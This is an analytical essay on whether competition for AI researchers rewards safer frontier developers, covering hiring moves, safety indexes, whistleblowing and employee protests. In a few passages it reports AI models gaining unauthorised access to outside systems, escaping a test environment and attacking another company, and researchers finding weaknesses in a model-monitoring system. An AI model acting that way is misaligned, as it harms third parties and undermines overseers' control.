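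| Lilian Weng | Thinking Machines to OpenAI | Co-founder | Cited her health and a wish for a more focused job; reportedly hired to work on recursive self-improvement |

Conmy is the only one of the six whose reported reasons or plans mention safety. His case favors Anthropic, because he had helped build Google's models and was moving into safety work. But he announced what he would work on without saying that he preferred Anthropic's conduct to Google's. He may have wanted to join a particular team.

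Adler and Pritzel seem to have followed a colleague. Weng reportedly works on recursive self-improvement, which Zarkesh blamed Anthropic for pushing its rivals towards. Jumper, Adler, Pritzel and Shazeer did not respond when Love and colleagues asked for comment, so we can only guess at their motives. Six famous people are also a poor sample of the thousands who move without press coverage.

### Other reasons to move

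Shares explain a lot about who leaves Google. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and an employee who joins before then can make far more than Google is likely to pay her. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Fortune that people were leaving because of cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, low morale, and frustration at Google's place in the AI race. They didn't list safety as a reason. Amodei has worried that some recruits come to Anthropic for the money, according to a source who spoke to Axios. But shares don't explain as well why people choose Anthropic over OpenAI, since both could offer them.

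*Computing power* matters because a researcher can't test a promising idea without a large share of the company's machines. Google has plenty of computing power, so the trouble in Shazeer's case was who controlled it. A researcher with that complaint will go wherever someone promises her the machines, and a developer that spends much of its computing power on safety tests has less to offer her.

The quality of a developer's models is harder to separate from the other reasons researchers join. In mid-2025 Anthropic's latest models beat OpenAI's and Google's on important coding tests, and people like to work on the best product. But good models also depend on good researchers. If safety attracted the first few excellent researchers, and their work attracted the next hundred, then safety started the process, even though the hundred would truthfully say they came for the model. Karnofsky gives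 a similar account of how Anthropic keeps up with its rivals.

Friends and former colleagues have a similar effect. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so its early staff knew whom to recruit there, which could account for some of the unexplained factor of five. Those founders say they left over safety, so their friends may have shared their views. We therefore can't tell from records of who moved whether an OpenAI engineer joined Anthropic because of friends there or because of concerns about safety.

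Researchers may well have left DeepMind because they wanted more freedom to publish and to choose their own research. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews of research papers and delayed some by six months. Zeki's founder says that DeepMind's ability to attract and keep researchers declined at about the same time. One former DeepMind engineer told Fortune that people who had joined a research lab "suddenly" found themselves building products for Google. The biologists Stern studied accepted lower pay for similar freedom. But the other frontier developers also publish less than they used to, so this explains why researchers left DeepMind better than it explains why they chose Anthropic. Some of DeepMind's best-known researchers, such as David Silver, started their own companies instead.

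Safety probably matters most when people choose between OpenAI and Anthropic. Both are young companies with leading models and valuable shares, so other reasons to prefer one over the other are weaker than in a comparison with Google. Growth also explains less of SignalFire's ratio for this pair than for any other. This is a reasonable guess about a modest number of people, but little can be inferred from it about the much larger number who join either company from Meta, Stripe or Amazon.

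### Data that would isolate safety

A record of competing offers would help most. A page on SignalFire's site says that 95% of people who receive an offer from Anthropic accept it, but that tells us little without knowing what else they could have had. With every offer each researcher held, an economist could give each one a score,

score = a × log(pay) + b × safety + c × everything else

and find the weights that best predict which offers people accept. Dividing b by a gives the value of safety in pay. If a were 2 and b were 0.2, one more point on the safety scale would be worth about 10% of pay.

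There are only a handful of frontier developers, and all of Anthropic's offers in a given month come with the same safety record, models, founders and share price. Even with data on 10,000 offers, an economist could not tell which of these influenced people's choices. To separate their effects, the economist would need a developer's safety practice to change while the rest stayed roughly the same.

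Departures after a sudden safety decision can help estimate its effect. Suppose 1% of researchers leave each of two developers every month, and one developer then drops a safety commitment. Over the next three months, its monthly rate rises to 1.8%, while the other's rises to 1.2% because a rich start-up is hiring from both. The difference of 0.6 percentage points a month is a fair estimate of the decision's effect. If the developer that dropped the commitment had 1,000 researchers, that would mean 18 more departures over the three months than the 36 expected without the decision. Chance alone typically moves that expected number up or down by about six, so an effect of this size should be visible.

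OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling very powerful AI and Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause could each serve as such a test. Anyone running it would have to count capability researchers separately and check whether those who left went to a safer company or just a richer one. They should also look at declined job offers, because candidates can turn down an offer the same week, while employees often wait months for shares or a bonus before they resign.

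## Whether employees can tell which developer is safer

Researchers who care about safety can favour safer developers only if they can identify them. Karnofsky thinks people outside a company can judge its conduct from the news. But the news rarely covers how well a developer guards its models against theft, or whether anyone inside can overrule the chief executive about a release.

### Signs that are hard to fake

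In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how employers could infer from a degree that an applicant was able, even if the degree taught her nothing useful. This works if less able people would find the degree too hard to be worth getting. Economists call such a sign a *costly signal*. A researcher choosing between AI developers is in the employer's position, trying to judge the developers' quality from the signals they send.

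A signal separates careful developers from careless ones if

careful developer's cost < value of a reputation for safety < careless developer's cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reputation for safety attracts better recruits worth $100 million a year. A developer can earn that reputation by letting outside reviewers hold back its models until it fixes any serious faults they find. Each week of delay costs $20 million. A careful developer expects two weeks of delay a year, or $40 million. A careless one has far more faults to fix and expects twenty weeks, or $400 million. Only the careful developer gains by inviting reviewers, so applicants can tell which developer is careful by seeing which one invites them.

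A signal does not show applicants which developer is safer just because it is expensive. If a $60 million advertising campaign could buy a reputation for safety, both developers would pay for it, and applicants still could not tell which was safer.

If researchers came to care so much about safety that a reputation for it was worth $500 million, the careless developer would invite the reviewers too. Applicants could no longer tell the two developers apart by whether they invite reviewers, but that would hardly matter, because the careless developer would have to fix its faults. Copying a slogan instead would make nobody safer. A stronger preference for safety among researchers therefore makes both being safe and pretending to be safe more profitable.

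### What a developer can show

A mission statement fails the test, since any company can write one for almost nothing.

A published safety policy is a little better because breaking it is embarrassing, but the company can also rewrite it. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), outside reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development.

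A large safety team is expensive, but even a careless developer may want one because some safety research also improves the product. Applicants can count the team's members on LinkedIn, but they can't see whether the team gets the computing power it needs or whether anyone listens to it. OpenAI's team for controlling very powerful AI looked like an impressive commitment to safety, but the company later disbanded it.

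Delaying a release can be a strong sign that a developer is careful if its model is ready and a rival is about to overtake it. Careful and careless developers both lose sales by waiting, but a careful one also values preventing the harm that an earlier release may cause. However, companies delay products for many reasons, such as a shortage of computing power, and they would all rather attribute the delay to caution.

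Binding outside review is the best of these signs, because a careless developer would find it harder to accept than a careful one would, and accepting it would make the careless developer safer. No frontier developer clearly offers it yet, though outside reviewers do publish criticism. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published a review of what Anthropic's latest risk report said about models misbehaving in high-stakes settings. A METR employee and someone from Redwood Research also spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to watch for misbehaviour by its own models, and found several new weaknesses. A developer needs some confidence to let outsiders publish such findings, but being able to publish a weakness gives reviewers much less power than being able to stop a release.

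Developers can also show what they care about by giving something up now, which is better evidence than a promise to do so later. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its models, because it objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The refusal doesn't prove that Anthropic is careful about everything else, and it probably appealed to recruits, since many researchers oppose work on weapons.

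### The AI Safety Index

The most thorough public comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, covering 37 indicators. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

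| Company | Average score | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
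| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

An applicant can learn from the index that the top three companies do much more on safety than xAI or Mistral, but it is less helpful for choosing among the three. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points, roughly the difference between a C+ and a B-, and much of that lead comes from governance and information sharing. The two companies have the same grade for testing their models for dangers, and the same poor grade for preparing to control much more powerful ones.

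The institute admits that it can't check what companies tell it and often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from a secretive one. It left out spending on protecting models from theft because companies rarely disclose it. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't answer the survey, so some of the fall may reflect its silence. An applicant could still reasonably count that silence against xAI, because a company with good answers has a reason to give them.

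Some indicators also reflect the institute's own views. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. A researcher might think a developer is very careful and still not want it to sign the statement. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* adds that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model behaves in use.

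The reviewers found that leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI sounded more reassuring in public than their companies' commercial and political conduct justified. The institute concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice.

### System cards and incident reports

When developers release a model, they usually publish a *system card*, which describes how they tested it and what they found. Researchers can judge these documents better than most readers. But the developer chooses which tests to run, and the card has no results for the others. None of the nine companies, for example, had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. Outside testing can also come late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after its own staff had been using it widely for some time.

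Incident reports show what went wrong in practice, but they can make an honest developer look worse than a secretive one. In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. If one developer had four such incidents and reported them all, while another had ten and reported one, an applicant who counted reports would choose the second developer, even though it had more incidents.

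In the summer of 2026, Joe Benton, a safety team leader at Anthropic, and Josh Engels, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, left for METR to investigate incidents of this kind. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that, in interviews with NBC News, both called for more openness about such incidents. No federal law requires developers to report them.

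Engels's choice is some evidence against the idea that worried researchers gather at the safest developer. He had enjoyed his job at Google and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026). He is only one safety researcher, but he knew the field well and could have worked at any of three leading developers. He decided he could do more good outside all of them.

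### What former employees could not say

Applicants can learn about a developer from its former employees, but some of them have had a financial reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. He also said OpenAI had never carried it out. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

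Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements. It publicly gave them up in July 2024, after the criticism of OpenAI. A co-founder described some of the wording as ambiguous, but some former employees said it had plainly stopped them from criticising the company.

*Non-disparagement* clauses like these most benefit the developers whose former employees have the most to criticize. Suppose ten people with serious complaints leave a careless developer, and one leaves a careful developer. If the careless developer persuades nine of the ten to sign such a clause, applicants hear complaints from one former employee of each company.

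The clauses also make people who refuse to sign them more believable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had been prepared to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth to speak freely. Someone with only a personal grievance would be unlikely to risk so much.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked developers to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after other methods had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried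 them was legal.

Two years later, developers had granted only some of these requests. The Future of Life Institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on each of 29 criteria. Anthropic and Google scored 9, OpenAI 7 and Meta 0 for stating that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't stop someone from raising safety concerns. Google scored 10, OpenAI 5 and Anthropic 0 for protecting people who go to the press as a last resort. No company scored above 0 for regularly measuring how well its system works, for example by tracking how long investigations take and how often people suffer retaliation.

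A developer with a good policy can still treat its employees badly. Meta's policy scored 4.7 overall, not far behind Anthropic's 5.7, but the reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it. Illinois has passed similar provisions in SB 315, which the institute lists among state laws that are in force or due to take effect.

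California's protection covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so a capability researcher who notices something alarming may fall outside it. Because it mainly protects reports to the authorities and within the company, it does little to help applicants find out what employees know.

Illinois's law also requires independent audits. If the auditors publish enough detail, applicants can compare developers without relying on the companies to volunteer the information.

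### Whether insiders know better

Employees know much more than outsiders about their own employer. But choosing the safer developer requires comparing developers, and few people have worked at more than one. An Anthropic researcher may know how often her managers have overruled a safety team, but not how often this happens at OpenAI.

Insiders' public warnings are often too general to help employees judge which developer is safer. Samuel Marks of Anthropic said researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" and no reliable way to control models' goals, according to Fortune (2026), which is a reason to worry about every developer. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions." He did not say exactly why he was leaving, according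 to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). His letter suggests that Anthropic, the company with the best grades, made compromises, but it does not show whether Anthropic made fewer than other developers.

Insiders can also mislead applicants without meaning to. Some critics argue that because so many of Anthropic's staff joined out of concern about AI, its leaders have a strong reason to appear to share the staff's values, whatever they would do under pressure. The critics' best evidence is that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer includes a promise to pause unilaterally. Before the change, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, told a sceptic that the conditions under which Anthropic "commits to pausing" were very clear. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong,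 says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

The policy itself was weaker than that, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it, and the previous version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. An applicant could have learned more by reading the document closely than by asking an enthusiastic employee. thezvi recalls a similar disappointment. Many people understood from Anthropic's staff that the company would not push forward the frontier of what AI can do, and some made career decisions on that basis. The company later did push it forward, and people then heard that it had never promised not to.

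Hubinger replies that he was describing where the policy's lines were, and never claimed that they could not move. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, admits that the company misjudged how willing governments and other developers would be to cooperate, but says the new commitments still have some value because outsiders can check more of them. Karnofsky argues that a company that doesn't yet understand the risks will make some bad rigid commitments and regret them. He thinks some people probably relied on the old promise, though he has seen few specific examples.

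These are reasonable arguments for changing the policy, and even Habryka thinks the old version was unworkable, but they are less reassuring for an applicant. If senior staff believed the promise was firm, working at Anthropic did not make them good judges of it, and if they knew it wasn't, applicants could not rely on what they said. thezvi now trusts a stand a company takes today more than one it promises to take later.

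### How much researchers need to see

In the break-even example, lower pay for 300 researchers saved a developer $45 million a year, enough to cover a $40 million testing programme. The example assumed that all 300 knew about the programme and believed it was real. If only half of them did, the developer would save $22.5 million and lose money on the programme. The developer breaks even only if at least eight in nine researchers can tell that the programme is real.

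A publicity campaign that persuaded the same half would also save $22.5 million, and it might cost $5 million. So if researchers can't see much of a developer's safety practice, the developer may profit from looking safe even when it wouldn't profit from being safe.

Researchers can probably see enough to avoid the worst developers and to reward practices that outsiders can check, such as publishing system cards or letting METR examine a model. They are much less able to reward a developer for protecting its models from theft or for giving its safety team enough computing power. A developer that competes for their approval therefore has more reason to commission another published review than to improve its security.

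## What has followed when employees pressed their employers

Employees can see things at their company that applicants can't, and some have tried to change them. Since 2018, staff at AI developers have signed petitions and resigned publicly, and in one case nearly all of a company's employees threatened to leave together. Their results seem to depend on what they asked for and whether their employer believed they would leave. How long a concession lasts also matters, because a company can grant a request while its staff are angry and withdraw it once they calm down.

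A company that thinks only of its own interests gives way if

p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the employees will leave if the company refuses their request, L is what the company would lose if they left, and C is what it would lose by granting the request. If the company's leaders already want what the employees want, C is zero or less, and the leaders would agree even if nobody threatened to leave.

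### Project Maven

In 2018 many Google employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 of them signed a petition against it and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* (2026). The signers were nearly 5% of the roughly 85,000 people then employed by Google's parent company, Alphabet. They asked Google to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for war.

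The employees got most of what they wanted. Google declined to renew its Project Maven contract, according to NewsGhana's *Hundreds of Google Staff Demand CEO Block Pentagon's Classified AI Access*, and published principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Few employees had left, but other technology companies were eager to hire AI engineers, so Google had reason to expect more resignations. Agreeing also meant giving up little revenue. Press reports at the time valued Google's part in Maven at about $9 million to begin with, although some managers hoped it would lead to much larger contracts.

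The petition changed what Google did, but another company was willing to take the business, and the work continued. Military staff now use Palantir's Maven system to help identify potential targets, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*.

Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 the company removed the language about weapons and surveillance from its principles, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote a post that cited global competition for leadership in AI as the reason. By December the Pentagon was offering all its personnel a platform that runs on Google's Gemini. Google had written the principles itself, so it could change them without anyone else's consent. Alphabet's workforce had also more than doubled since the protest, so most of its staff had joined afterward.

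### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 and said he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the directors stepped down and reinstated him. Altman was back in less than a week, most of the directors left, and he still runs the company three years later.

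The signatories' threat to leave was very credible because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire all of them, so they could go without losing their income or their colleagues. If they had left, OpenAI would have had almost no staff. The directors had to give up their seats to grant the request, but the company itself lost very little.

The number of signatures also protected the people who signed. An employee who signs a protest alone may lose her job, but a company can't dismiss 90% of its workforce. Each new signature therefore makes the next one safer, and a campaign that passes a certain size can grow quickly.

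None of this made OpenAI more careful. The signatories did not ask for safer practice, and many of them had money at stake. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Signing the letter doesn't prove indifference to safety, since some signatories may have thought the company's collapse would be worse for safety than Altman's return.

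A similar threat might not work for a safety demand. Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff in 2023 because it wanted them to carry on with the same work. If 90% of a developer's staff threatened to leave unless it delayed its next model by a year, a competitor would have much less reason to hire them, because they would plan to work more slowly.

### What Leike's resignation changed

Six months after the letter, Leike and Sutskever resigned from the team that OpenAI had set up to control much more powerful AI. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and had been "sailing against the wind". Sutskever did not complain in public and said he was confident that OpenAI would build AI that was safe and beneficial.

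OpenAI never gave the team that much before disbanding it. A fifth of a developer's computing power is a lot to give up, because the developer could use it to train and sell models. Only a few people were asking for it, and most of them were safety researchers, whose departure would not delay the next product.

OpenAI did make some less demanding changes. It dropped the threat to former employees' shares after the press exposed it, and at the end of May 2024 it created a Safety and Security Committee on its board. Altman was a member until that September. The committee still existed in October 2026, but it gave the researchers oversight when they had asked for resources.

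A resignation can put pressure on a company mainly because the company may make concessions to keep colleagues who share the departing employee's views. Leike's resignation had a more direct effect on Anthropic, which gained an experienced leader for its safety research. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led much of the work on making its models useful, also moved to Anthropic in August 2024. He said he wanted to concentrate on making AI behave as intended, and that OpenAI had not failed to support such work. He left Anthropic about six months later and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. These moves look more like researchers sorting themselves among companies than a race to the top on safety, since OpenAI did not try to win anyone back by rebuilding the team.

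### The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told defence bodies to stop using its technology, and Anthropic sued, according to Financial Express' *We call on you, Sundar* (2026).

Anthropic's leaders took this position themselves, so the dispute doesn't show that employees forced them to. But it gave staff at other developers a precedent to cite. In February, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified work almost as soon as the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. After heavy criticism from staff and the public, it kept the agreement but within days added wording against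 deliberate surveillance of Americans. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware team, resigned over the deal anyway.

On 27 April more than 600 Google employees urged their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work, because they would have no way of knowing how the military used their models on secret networks. About two-fifths of the signatories worked at DeepMind and a similar share in the cloud business, according to NewsGhana, and more than 20 were directors or vice presidents. Google signed the deal within hours. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Department of War named Google as one of eight companies with such agreements.

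The contract does restrict autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight. This restriction could be a concession to the staff, but Google could equally have negotiated it before they wrote. Under the contract, Google also can't "control or veto" lawful government decisions, which leaves the employees' main objection unanswered.

The different outcomes in 2018 and 2026 are easier to understand with some rough figures. Suppose each signatory had a 1% chance of leaving, and that replacing one cost $500,000 in 2018 and $2 million in 2026. (These numbers are invented.) The expected loss from refusing the petition was then

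- in 2018, 4,000 × 1% × $500,000 = $20 million, against a contract worth about $9 million at first;
- in 2026, 600 × 1% × $2 million = $12 million, against a contract worth up to $200 million, the figure IBTimes UK gives for deals of this type.

About 100 of the 600 signatories would have had to leave for the loss to match the value of the 2026 contract. Somewhat fewer departures would have matched the company's profit from it, since a company doesn't keep all its revenue as profit. But Anthropic's experience suggested that refusing the Pentagon could cost a company far more than one contract.

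A few people left. One was a Google director, whose departure in June is the subject of *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026). Alex Turner, who had worked on safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned the same month. According to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*, he wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign. If they did, their reassurance probably made it harder to organise opposition while the decision could still be changed.

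Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori, who had joined to work on routing power through the electrical grid, used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the deal. She told the BBC that colleagues were afraid to speak because it might harm their careers. Google, which has kept the contract, replied that it has channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation.

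In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 31% of AI researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their employer began working on autonomous weapons. Google's contract officially restricts such weapons, so the comparison is inexact. But Google has about 190,000 employees and only a handful are known to have resigned, which suggests that researchers are much more willing to say they would leave than to leave.

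### Pacing the Frontier

The largest campaign about the dangers of AI itself came in July 2026, when employees of frontier developers signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control it, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing that progress. In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Stan (2026) counted 1,134 signatories as of 28 July, and the total soon passed 1,200.

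Commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown rather than begin one. This let people sign even if they thought slowing down now would be a mistake. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam said he did not know what form the tools should take.

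This statement is a doubtful example of employees pressing their employers. The signatories included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and senior people at Meta and Google DeepMind. Nobody threatened to leave. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the statement, which was easy because doing so required no immediate sacrifice. A company that fears losing its lead if it slows down alone also has an interest in rules that would slow its rivals.

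The statement could still have been useful, because a developer has more reason to be careful if it expects its rivals to be careful too. That expectation is more reasonable when the chief scientists of rival companies are on a public list of people who want the option to slow down. Schulman gave much the same reason for signing. He also wanted developers to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

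When Amodei called in September for the industry to slow its pace, President Trump dismissed such calls as a "hoax", and OpenAI and Anthropic kept training more powerful models, according to Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*. Both companies still endorse the idea of pacing, but endorsing it does not in itself make their practices safer.

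### Leaving the developer with the best reputation

Two researchers' resignations from Anthropic drew wide attention in 2026. The first was Mrinank Sharma, the head of its safeguards research, who left in February. He warned that the world was in peril but made no specific request, and no change at Anthropic is known to have resulted. Later that month the company removed its promise to pause unilaterally, though there is no sign that his departure influenced the decision.

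Jacob Coxon resigned in September after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announcing in a post that "neither company is acting responsibly" in their race towards AI that can improve itself. He researched *pretraining*, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, so he was the kind of capability researcher a developer's lead depends on. His post had more than 115 million views, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

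Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, and he found its safety efforts sincere. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to stay ahead. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he had nevertheless come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

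When Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic, he rewarded the developer he thought was safer, as the talent argument supposes. His later departure from Anthropic rewarded no one, because he knew of no frontier developer that offered what he wanted. Competition for talent can't satisfy a researcher who objects to the race between developers. Coxon seems to have understood this, since he accepted that his departure alone would not slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

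He left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so he gave up money to say what he thought. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which could benefit from bad publicity for Anthropic, but he criticised both companies equally. In November he pledged to donate his equity, as Zvi notes in *AI #195*.

Evan Hubinger, who leads some of Anthropic's safety research, responded to the resignation by saying that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Within days, Amodei published his essay on pacing the industry, and Altman promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to OpenAI. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. These steps were substantial, but one resignation probably wasn't their main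 cause.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who press their company also have to consider whether it might dismiss them. At the start of October 2026 OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

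OpenAI and the dismissed employees disagree about why it fired them. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was for how he had communicated with METR, which he regarded as his job. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email, which she had received for recruiting and had asked the IT staff to remove. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct in how they handled information. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns but did not disclose details.

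Wiblin finds OpenAI's reasons suspicious because they differed from person to person although the meetings took place at the same time. He also mentions a Wall Street Journal report that the firings resulted from an investigation into leaks. The three deny leaking anything to the press. An outsider can't settle this without evidence OpenAI has kept private, and the company may have had a good reason it can't easily publish.

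The dismissals could discourage other employees, whatever the reason for them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that colleagues no longer knew where the limits were. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, to let staff work openly with safety organisations under clear rules, and not to make its models harder to monitor. Researchers can currently often spot trouble by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and the three wanted developers to preserve that ability.

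OpenAI agreed with much of this the next day. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that the whole industry should commit to keeping models monitorable. By early December it was giving evaluators some form of access. But Altman had promised this in September, before the dismissals, so the letter can at most have made the promise harder to break. The statement contained no new rules for working with outside organisations, and OpenAI did not rehire anyone.

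Dissent continued in November, when more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees doubted that their companies could ever safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Because the sources were anonymous, it's impossible to tell how many employees they represent. They may have wanted anonymity partly because of what had happened in October. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

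### Employees, incidents and politicians

Several things happened at once in 2026, so it is hard to say what caused any particular concession. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, points out that about a week before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked another company. Anthropic and Meta later reported similar attacks by their models, and some politicians began to call for a pause. The events of that summer might have made any executive more cautious, even one whose staff had no complaints. They also alarmed the staff, so employee protests and company concessions would have risen together even if neither caused the other.

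Amodei published his essay days after Coxon's resignation, the best-known of the year, but he had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Altman had also said in July that developers might have to pace themselves. Because both men were already moving in this direction, the order of events doesn't show whether the resignation influenced them.

There is better evidence that employees supplied the ideas. Korbak and colleagues credit Wang with coining the term "pacing", which 394 OpenAI employees then helped to popularise by signing the statement. Less than two months later, Amodei used the word in the title of his essay. A chief executive frightened by an incident may want to act without knowing what to do, and may then adopt a proposal that employees have already worked out. Employees can influence a company this way, but they do so through persuasion rather than competition for talent.

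The military cases are easier to interpret. No security incident pushed Google to leave Maven, so the petition is by far the most likely reason it left. In 2026 the government opposed what the employees wanted, and Google sided with the government.

### Numbers, cost and agreement

The number of signatures is a poor guide to success. About 600 employees failed at Google in 2026, while a similar number succeeded at OpenAI in 2023, where they were almost the entire company and another employer was ready to hire them. The share of staff who sign is a better guide, but the 4,000 who opposed Maven also succeeded, and they were only about 5% of Alphabet's staff.

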